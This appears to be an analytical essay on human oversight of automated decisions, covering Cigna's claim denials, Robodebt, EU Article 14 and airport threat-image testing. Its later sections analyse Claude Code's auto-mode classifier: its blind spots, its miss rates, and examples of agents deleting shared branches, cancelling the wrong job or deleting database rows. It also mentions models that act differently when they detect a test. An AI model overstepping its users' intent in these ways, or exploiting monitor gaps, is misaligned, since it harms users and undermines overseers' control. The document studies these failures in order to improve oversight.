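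A clean sample puts a limit on the error rate. If a share p of the outputs are wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to about 5% when p is 3/n. So after n clean checks, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If she checks 500 of 10,000 outputs and finds nothing wrong, the rate is probably below 0.6%, which still allows up to 60 errors.

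The upper limit on the error rate barely depends on the size of the batch, so sampling works well for large batches. If a person checked 500 items out of 10 million and found no errors, the limit would also be 0.6%, but that would allow up to 60,000 errors.

The limit on p depends on the checker's catch rate. Someone who notices half of the errors she looks at finds them at a rate of p/2, so the limit doubles to 1.2%, or 120 errors. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused the dangerous command, the limit would be 4.4%, or about 440 errors.

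Much of the strength of Dodge and Romig's method comes from inspecting every item in the batches that fail. Suppose the factory rejects a batch of 10,000 if the 500 checks find even one defect, and the full inspection then catches every defect. If 0.2% of items are defective, about 63% of batches fail, and an average of seven defects per batch remain. That is the highest average at any defect rate, because a better process makes fewer defects and a worse one has more batches rejected and fully inspected. But an engineer whose agents write 424 hours of reading a week could not fully review 63% of their batches. She could have an agent redo a failed batch and then sample the new version, but the agent might repeat the mistake.

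The reasoning assumes a random sample. Supervisors can sample agents' work at random, but they often look at whatever an agent mentions in its summary or a sorting agent has flagged. Checking flagged outputs helps find errors, but it is a poor way to estimate how many there are in the rest of the work. If a computer draws the sample after the work is finished, the agent can't predict which items someone will check, which is useful with models that behave differently when they detect a test.

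A supervisor who has checked one batch of work has to assume that the system is stable in order to rely on the next. This assumption fails whenever an agent gets a new kind of task or a new model. The work also may not divide into comparable items. A redesigned database, for example, is one large output whose parts can each look right and still not work together.

The assumption that errors are about equally serious also fails for agents. Sixty faulty relays cost roughly sixty times as much as one, but an agent's sixty errors might all be typing mistakes, or one of them might be an email that sends the customer list to a stranger. Sampling is of little use against serious errors that are very rare. To be 95% confident that they occur less than once in a million outputs, the supervisor would need to check about three million outputs and find none.

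A factory can also keep a batch in the warehouse until the sample has passed. Programmers can likewise hold back code changes, but nobody can hold back an email that an agent has sent. Some engineers therefore check the riskiest actions one by one. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when a session can change live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. This keeps the number of full checks small, but it works only if he can tell beforehand which actions are risky. The disguised malicious command that Willison described would be among the thousands that the engineer leaves to auto mode.

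## When is human oversight only a formality, and can the law prevent it?

The engineer at Gusto checks risky actions by hand because he wants to catch mistakes, and his employer presumably wants him to. Other supervisors work for organisations that gain little from their checks and lose time or money on them. Such an organisation may keep a person formally in charge but arrange the work so that she checks little, or could change little. Under this thin oversight, she catches almost none of the mistakes, even at the start of the day before she is tired.

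### 1.2 seconds per claim

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, lacked vitamin D. His health plan, which the insurer Cigna managed, refused to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the refusal in 2023, using internal records and interviews with former Cigna staff. The doctor who signed it had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used the same system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 20,000 hours, which is about what 60 doctors would work full time over those two months.

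The system, PXDX, is much simpler than an AI model. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepts for each illness, and a computer flags claims that don't match. According to former employees, medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one of them said, and 50 claims took about 10 seconds. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the signature served a legal purpose even when it involved no medical judgment.

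According to Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, an ordinary denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to review them. Once nobody had to open a file, Cigna could profitably deny claims that it used to pay. In 2014 it added a test for nerve damage to the list, after estimating that this would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Careful reviews would have used up much of that saving.

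Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to explain further. Cigna pointed out that the reviews came after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted the system's stated purpose because Cigna had been paying these claims before. The records don't show how many denials were wrong, and a good list could be right about most claims, but patients could not count on a doctor to catch its mistakes.

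### Quotas, missing files and discipline

Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had cleared. It also set time targets for its slower reviews. In early 2022 a doctor was supposed to take four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, and four and a half to decide on a hospital discharge, according to an article on the website of PNHP, an organisation of doctors who campaign for national health insurance. Debby Day, who reviewed cases at Cigna, recalled colleagues telling her that four minutes was too short "if you want to do a good job".

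A time target also favours agreement. A doctor who accepts a recommended denial can click and move on, but one who doubts it has to read the file and write down her reasons. If her employer counts only finished cases, the extra work makes her look slow.

The PXDX doctors lacked information as well as time, so more time alone would not have been enough. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims came without basic facts such as the patient's gender. Van Terheyden's symptoms were in his medical record, which nobody had to open before signing.

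Employers can also penalise disagreement directly. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days a patient would need in a rehabilitation centre or nursing home. Managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and employees who missed this target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions. Under such a target, a case manager can still keep one patient longer, but she has to send others home sooner or explain the difference to her supervisor.

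### Robodebt

The Australian government removed people altogether from the decision to demand money back from welfare recipients. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for the whole year. When the two didn't match, staff at the Department of Human Services had usually investigated before demanding repayment, for example by asking the employer for details. They could handle about 20,000 cases a year.

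From 2015 the department automated this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the figures differed, she had to explain why, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she didn't, the system could calculate a debt from the average. By the end of 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

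Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her average income over the year is $1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reports earning nothing in each of the 13 fortnights after losing her job, but the software uses the average and records $1,000 of undeclared income for each one. An official who looked at her payslips would see the mistake at once.

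In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on such averages was unlawful. It had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

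Robodebt is some of the best evidence that human checks can be worth having. The officials it removed had the authority to drop a case and could get the evidence they needed. Without them, a simple arithmetic error reached hundreds of thousands of people. But putting a person back would not have been enough, because an official who approved averaged debts as quickly as Cigna's doctors worked would have let nearly all of them through and made the scheme look more respectable.

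### Does the requirement make bad systems easier to adopt?

Ben Green thinks human oversight is often only a formality. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight when governments use algorithms. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone. Others stress that officials must remain free to overrule the algorithm, or require their involvement to be "meaningful".

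Green argues first that people often can't do what these policies ask of them. They accept an algorithm's wrong advice, overrule its good advice, and have trouble judging how accurate it is. Giving an official the right to overrule the algorithm doesn't help if she can't tell when she should.

His second step is that policymakers who believe oversight works may accept an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. An agency may assume, for example, that its staff will catch 90% of a program's errors, although nobody has measured this. If they catch far fewer, the vendor can say that its product only gave advice, and the agency can say that an official had the final word.

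A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Loomis objected because the program's maker kept its method secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges go on using COMPAS, partly because they could disregard the score.

The first step of Green's argument has a lot of support, though the word "often" is an important qualifier. People in the flight simulation caught failures very efficiently when they had no other task, so a policy that gave officials enough time might achieve more than most of the 41 policies have. The second step is harder to test because nobody knows which algorithms governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise human oversight. Robodebt went ahead without that oversight.

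### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame may fall on the nearest person, who had little control over it. She named the idea after a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

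One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes rather than how the automation had handed over control. The crash in Tempe partly fits too. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She hadn't been watching the road, so much of the blame was fair, but nobody faced a criminal charge for Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car.

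The doctor whose name was on van Terheyden's letter is a less sympathetic case. Van Terheyden rightly suspected that she had taken little care over his claim. But she had not written the list or set the pace Cigna expected of her, and the letter did not name anyone who had.

### What is a weak check still worth?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a doctor's signature on a denial letter is better than none, because the doctor could lose her licence and a regulator can question her about what she read. Cigna had to attach a doctor to each denial, so ProPublica could count the signatures and report that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. If software alone had issued the denials, the company would have had no such average to explain.

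The other part of this reply is that a person provides a way to appeal. Van Terheyden appealed twice. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then asked for an independent review. Seven months after the test, a doctor from outside the company read his record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Unlike the first Cigna doctor, the outside doctor had the file and the time to read it.

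But an appeal only helps people who make one, and Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal a PXDX denial. If people with wrongly denied claims appealed at that rate, even a perfect appeals process would correct only one wrong denial in 20. People appeal more often when the stakes are higher. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover older Americans, patients appeal about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeed, according to congressional committee figures reported by ProPublica. The original reviews therefore got most of the appealed cases wrong, though the share of all refusals that are wrong may be much lower, because people probably appeal when they are surest of their case.

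Appeals may also leave the system unchanged. From 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals in Australia, ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaging income did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have bound it in other cases. It kept using averages for everyone else.

A government can guarantee an appeal to a person without requiring another person to approve every decision beforehand. It can also require a company to name the executive who approved the system, who has far more control over it than a doctor clicking through batches. The reply is therefore a good argument for appeals and named responsibility, but it gives little reason to keep a reviewer who approves decisions without examining them.

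### When does a human decision count?

European law has had to define what counts as a human decision since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

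The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person to the process, because Article 22 doesn't apply if a doctor's click counts as human involvement. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Signing after 1.2 seconds without looking at the file would almost certainly fail that test.

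The EU's Court of Justice decided a subtler case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that it merely supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

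The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency that calculated the score would owe applicants no explanation because it hadn't made the lending decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

Under the judgment, the score's actual influence therefore matters more than who formally decides. The judgment sets no threshold for how strong that influence must be, and the influence is difficult to assess from outside. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove that the score had a strong influence, just as a high approval rate doesn't prove that users of AI agents click by reflex.

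### What Article 14 requires

The GDPR gives people a right to object to decisions made without real human involvement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead requires companies to make human oversight possible for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices, but not most coding agents.

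The European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The second gives the aim of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds these measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

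The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Earlier research suggests how each ability could fall short in practice:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | How oversight could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | She understands it well but has stopped looking |
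| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over other evidence | She knows about the tendency and still follows the suggestion |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She reads it correctly but lacks the facts to judge whether it is right |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Her manager penalises overrides |
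| 4(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | She notices the problem too late |

The fifth paragraph concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

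Almost everything in Article 14 concerns what the system allows overseers to do. A provider could meet every clause while a deployer's staff still approved each output in 1.2 seconds. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the two articles cover power and knowledge well, but attention and intentions much less. Neither sets a minimum review time per case or a maximum share of errors that overseers may miss.

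The AI Act would probably not have applied to Cigna's list or Robodebt's averages, even if they had been used in Europe. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and both systems did just that. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI.

### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, no company has to comply with it.

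Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model rather than individual copies, so a company that sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. AI in machinery moves to that industry's own safety rules, which are supposed to reflect the same requirements by August 2028.

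The amendment also weakened companies' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI, including overseers, understand it sufficiently. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law, which matters when the law uses terms as vague as "effectively overseen". The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time.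 People who think Article 14 requires too little could make the same complaint, because its wording on oversight hasn't changed.

### Do overseers correct a discriminatory AI?

Article 14 lists fundamental rights among the things oversight should protect. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would protect one of these rights, freedom from discrimination. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), it recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

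The applicants were also real people, 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The human resources staff chose whom to hire for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to in the game. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants, with details of their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

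About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic, which is a clearer warning than overseers usually get in real workplaces.

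The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Blind obedience doesn't seem to have been the cause. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues take this as a sign of reluctance to rely on algorithms, and conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. But those preferences affected choices about equally whether people had the fair AI, the biased AI or no AI. The professionals seem to have added the AI's bias to their own, without correcting for either.

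The payments probably made participants less willing to correct the generic AI. It predicted performance slightly better than the fair one, and most would have earned more by following whichever AI they had. That advantage may be exaggerated, since the researchers had trained both AIs on the same group of applicants. Nobody told the participants to prevent discrimination, either. An employer who gave that instruction and rewarded people for following it might get a better result.

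However, the payments also resemble the incentives in an ordinary job, where staff are supposed to find good employees and reliable borrowers. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's point of view, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and said they seldom learned how their decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

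### What can a rule require, and what can an inspector verify?

An inspector can fairly easily check whether a system has a stop button, whether its overseers have been trained, and whether their contracts allow them to overrule it. Clause 4(b) would be much harder to check, because it concerns what an overseer is aware of. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and says that testing for either is likely to be complex.

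Records of reviewers' work can expose the worst cases. Many US states already required doctors to review claims, yet Cigna's system ran for more than a decade. Cigna's legal department had approved the idea, according to a former official who helped conceive it. The Maryland Insurance Administration told reporters that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. Cigna's spreadsheets held the figures an inspector would have needed to find out whether they were doing so. A law could require companies to record how long each review takes, whether the reviewer opens the file and how often reviewers disagree with the software, and to hand over the records on request.

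If the law set targets for these figures, though, companies could meet them without checking any better. A doctor who had to spend four minutes on a claim could leave it open while she did something else. Bank staff who had to overrule 5% of scores could choose which ones at random, which would add new mistakes to those already in the scores.

Testing whether oversight works means measuring how much harm it prevents. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't require anyone to measure the overseers' results. While the Act was still a proposal, an article in *The Parliament Magazine* argued that it should make such tests compulsory. Green would go further for government agencies, requiring them to justify using an algorithm at all and to present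 evidence that their staff can oversee it before the public decides whether to allow it.

Such evidence is easier to get for some decisions than for others. A tax office can recalculate a sample of debts and count the wrong ones, but an employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done. Discrimination may also be invisible in any single case. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers found the bias only by comparing thousands of choices. An inspector watching one banker choose between two applicants would have seen a trained professional weigh the AI's advice against other information and make a defensible decision.

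## How can oversight be made to work, and how would anyone know that it does?

An employer can find out how many errors a reviewer misses by planting some and counting how many she catches, as airports have done for years with the people who check passengers' bags on an X-ray screen. Watching the reviewer work wouldn't show this, because an error that nobody notices usually leaves no record.

### False guns in real suitcases

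The idea predates airport screening. According to Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later*, the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to bring the idea to airport checkpoints.

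Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something. If the item was one the system added, a message appears at once to say so, and she looks at the bag again without it. If she lets the bag through, the system records a miss. Airports typically add these pictures to 1% to 4% of bags. The method measures screeners' performance, and it should also help them find real threats by making targets less rare.

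*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examines how many false images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one, using four years of records from a European airport that cover nearly 1.2 million false images and 728 screeners. A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some images are much easier than others. The paper calculates the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance.

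About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 for most of the period, which is enough for a rough comparison. Decisions that affect someone's job, such as sending them for retraining, need at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener in the first six months and 324 in the last six. The number rose because the average score rose, leaving smaller differences between screeners to measure. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images.

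The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who did well on the false images were more likely to find the real items, so scores on the false images are useful. But screeners caught a larger share of the false images, and Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% on them should not be expected to find 90% of real threats. They want airports to keep the covert tests too, partly because screeners who see only false threats may stop expecting real ones.

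A company could test its programmers in the same way. In its experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic planted one dangerous command per person. A company could plant them all year, since the commands never have to run. If a team caught 80 of 100 planted commands, its catch rate would be 80%, give or take about eight percentage points. However, the test covers only mistakes that somebody has thought of. The company also has to remove any planted errors its staff miss, since a wrong amount planted in the accounts would otherwise stay there.

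### Why false alarms count too

A reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The airport's screeners may have done a milder version of this by rejecting too many bags, but there was no usable count of false alarms to check. The system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and many of those broke a real rule, such as the limit on liquids.

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability from her caution. Suppose that every command gives her some impression of danger. Dangerous commands give a stronger impression on average, but some safe ones look worse than some dangerous ones. She therefore sets a threshold and rejects everything above it. Her sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that dangerous and safe commands give her, measured in standard deviations. If the impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, then

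sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of dangerous commands that she rejects (her catch rate) and F is the share of safe ones that she rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.3. A reviewer who can't tell safe commands from dangerous ones rejects both at the same rate, so her sensitivity is zero.

The table shows four invented reviewers who each see 1,000 commands, 20 of them dangerous.

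| Reviewer | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 18 of 20 | 294 of 980 | 1.8 |
| Relaxed | 14 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 1.8 |
| Skilled | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 2.6 |
| Rejects nine in ten at random | 18 of 20 | 882 of 980 | 0 |

The cautious, skilled and random reviewers get the same score if they are tested only on planted errors. If a manager tells the relaxed reviewer to be more careful, the reviewer may turn into the cautious one, who stops four more dangerous commands but also 196 more safe ones. That is an improvement only if letting a dangerous command through does more than 49 times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

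Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In handover, the person takes over when the machine fails. In error detection, the person finds the machine's mistakes. In synergy, the person also leaves its correct outputs alone, ideally well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. Planted errors can test detection, but a test of synergy has to include false alarms.

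### Changing when people check, and for how long

A company that can measure how well its reviewers perform can test a change to how they work by measuring them again afterward. Few of the commonly proposed remedies have been tested this way, so most of the evidence for them is indirect.

One proposal is to ask people to approve only plans and actions that nobody can undo. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than commands. Claude Code already allows much of this. According to the Claude Code Docs, a programmer can write a rule that makes the agent ask before it uses a certain tool, and the rule holds in every permission mode. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, one of them dangerous, and the programmer's rules pick out 20, including the dangerous one. The chance that a given prompt is dangerous rises from 0.1% to 5%, and the research on rare targets suggests that the programmer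 would be more likely to catch the dangerous command. But rules cover only the dangers their author foresaw. Anthropic's testers also approved most of the dangerous commands they saw early in their sessions, so fewer prompts would not be enough by themselves.

Another remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found people agree with an AI system more often when they see its decision before forming their own. A radiologist could write down her reading of a scan before the software displays its own. But this doesn't guarantee independence. In the trial with the farming data, analysts who had already taken a position still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. If the radiologist's first reading is on file, the hospital can at least count how often she switches and check whether switching makes her more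 accurate.

Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer also takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, so it suits decisions that are few and serious. A programmer can't reasonably write all the code herself before reading the agent's version, but she could list the files the change should touch. That takes a minute and would let her spot an unexpected edit to the payment system.

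Airports rotate their screeners, and the EU lets them inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes, however, that researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study at high-workload checkpoints in which screeners' hit rate had dropped by 2% after ten minutes and fell faster as the shift went on.

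Rotating reviewers can reduce only the errors that come from time on the task. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 13.6% overall. If new testers had taken over after every few prompts, the overall rate might have risen to about 17%, with five in six dangerous commands still getting through. Unlike a baggage screener, who can start with the next bag, a new reviewer also has to work out what the agent has been doing.

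The last proposal is for the system to stop and ask when it is unsure, much as Toyoda's looms stopped when a thread broke. Counting how often an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks at the right times. Suppose 50 of an agent's next 1,000 tasks would go wrong without help, and it asks about 100 tasks, including 40 of those 50. Its questions have a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of about 6%. But if only five of the 100 questions concerned tasks that would have gone wrong, the agent did no better than if it had asked at random. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to check tasks where the agent did not ask. The published figures on how often Claude Code asks don't include such a check.

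### Can a better screen make the work better?

Reviewers may also do better if the work is less dull. Faas and colleagues studied this with the eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students. Halfway through the three-month study, the tutors described what they disliked about the task. In week nine, the researchers made six changes based partly on their answers.

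Two of the changes worked fairly well. Tutors could now filter the conversations and pick which ones to review, and seven of the eight valued this control. They had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels, and could now share interesting ones on a page open to all the tutors, which one said created "a sense of community". A button for saving a conversation until later was useful for getting a second opinion.

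The other three changes were meant to give tutors a stronger sense that their work had an effect. Tutors received comments on their feedback, but one wanted these more often and in real time. They could also send messages to students, though one tutor used this to correct the AI instead. Finally, the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, using the feedback tutors had written so far. Afterwards, seven tutors rated their sense of mastery higher than before and one rated it the same. Yet the tutors were still unsure whether their reviews mattered and still found the work repetitive. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing sense of impact was "not an interface problem but an oversight problem", since an interface cannot show reviewers the effect of their feedback if it has no effect.

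The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't establish how much the changes helped. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they noticed. Tutors who choose their own conversations may even miss more mistakes, if the dull conversations contain them. The researchers could have checked by planting some bad explanations. That would also have given tutors immediate feedback on whether they were right, as an airport screener gets whenever she presses the button.

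### How auto mode checks an agent

Anthropic has gone further than redesigning the approval screen. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic explained in March 2026, a classifier handles most approvals instead of the user.

Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent may read and search files freely, and it may edit files in the project folder because the user can review and reverse those edits later. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

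The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the files and web pages because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. A separate check looks for such instructions before the agent reads the material. The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

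More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. Several examples come from Anthropic's log of incidents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in version control, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

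The classifier's fast first stage errs on the side of blocking and passes anything suspicious to a slower stage, which reasons about it before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

### How well does it work?

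Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 of its employees' ordinary actions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the ones that went too far. With both stages, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. By the formula above, sensitivity rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second stage makes the classifier better at telling the two kinds of action apart as well as less cautious. With only 52 cases, though, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

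Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is better evidence than a staged test in one respect, because these users had something to lose. But they had also chosen their own mode. The Claude Code Docs recommend manual approval for sensitive work, so the users who chose it may already have been doing riskier things. Another AI model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions are not a random sample. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, harmful sessions would make up a smaller share of those flagged even if they were just as common overall.

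BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test of an earlier version, which had a less favourable result. The testers wrote 128 scenarios about clearing up files, cancelling jobs and similar chores, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, and wrongly blocked 22 of the other 111. Part of the reason for the misses is that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the actions that it received and should have blocked.

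It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth for an ordinary user. In the stress test, an AI model did most of the labelling, with some human verification, and many scenarios were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Still, miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81% in different tests show how much a checker's catch rate depends on which errors the testers choose.

### What does the person add to the classifier?

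In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier stopped 937 of the dangerous commands and the people stopped 143. A company that required approval from both might hope to catch many more than either. For two checks with catch rates d₁ and d₂, the share of errors that get past both is

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

provided that their misses are unrelated. With catch rates of 89.0% and 13.6%, that comes to 9.5%, or about 100 commands. In fact 110 got past both, which is 10.4%. The two checks together stopped 943, so the people added six.

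Those six were among the 116 commands that the classifier had allowed, so people caught about 5% of what it missed, compared with almost 15% of what it stopped. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands that the classifier missed probably looked harmless to people too.

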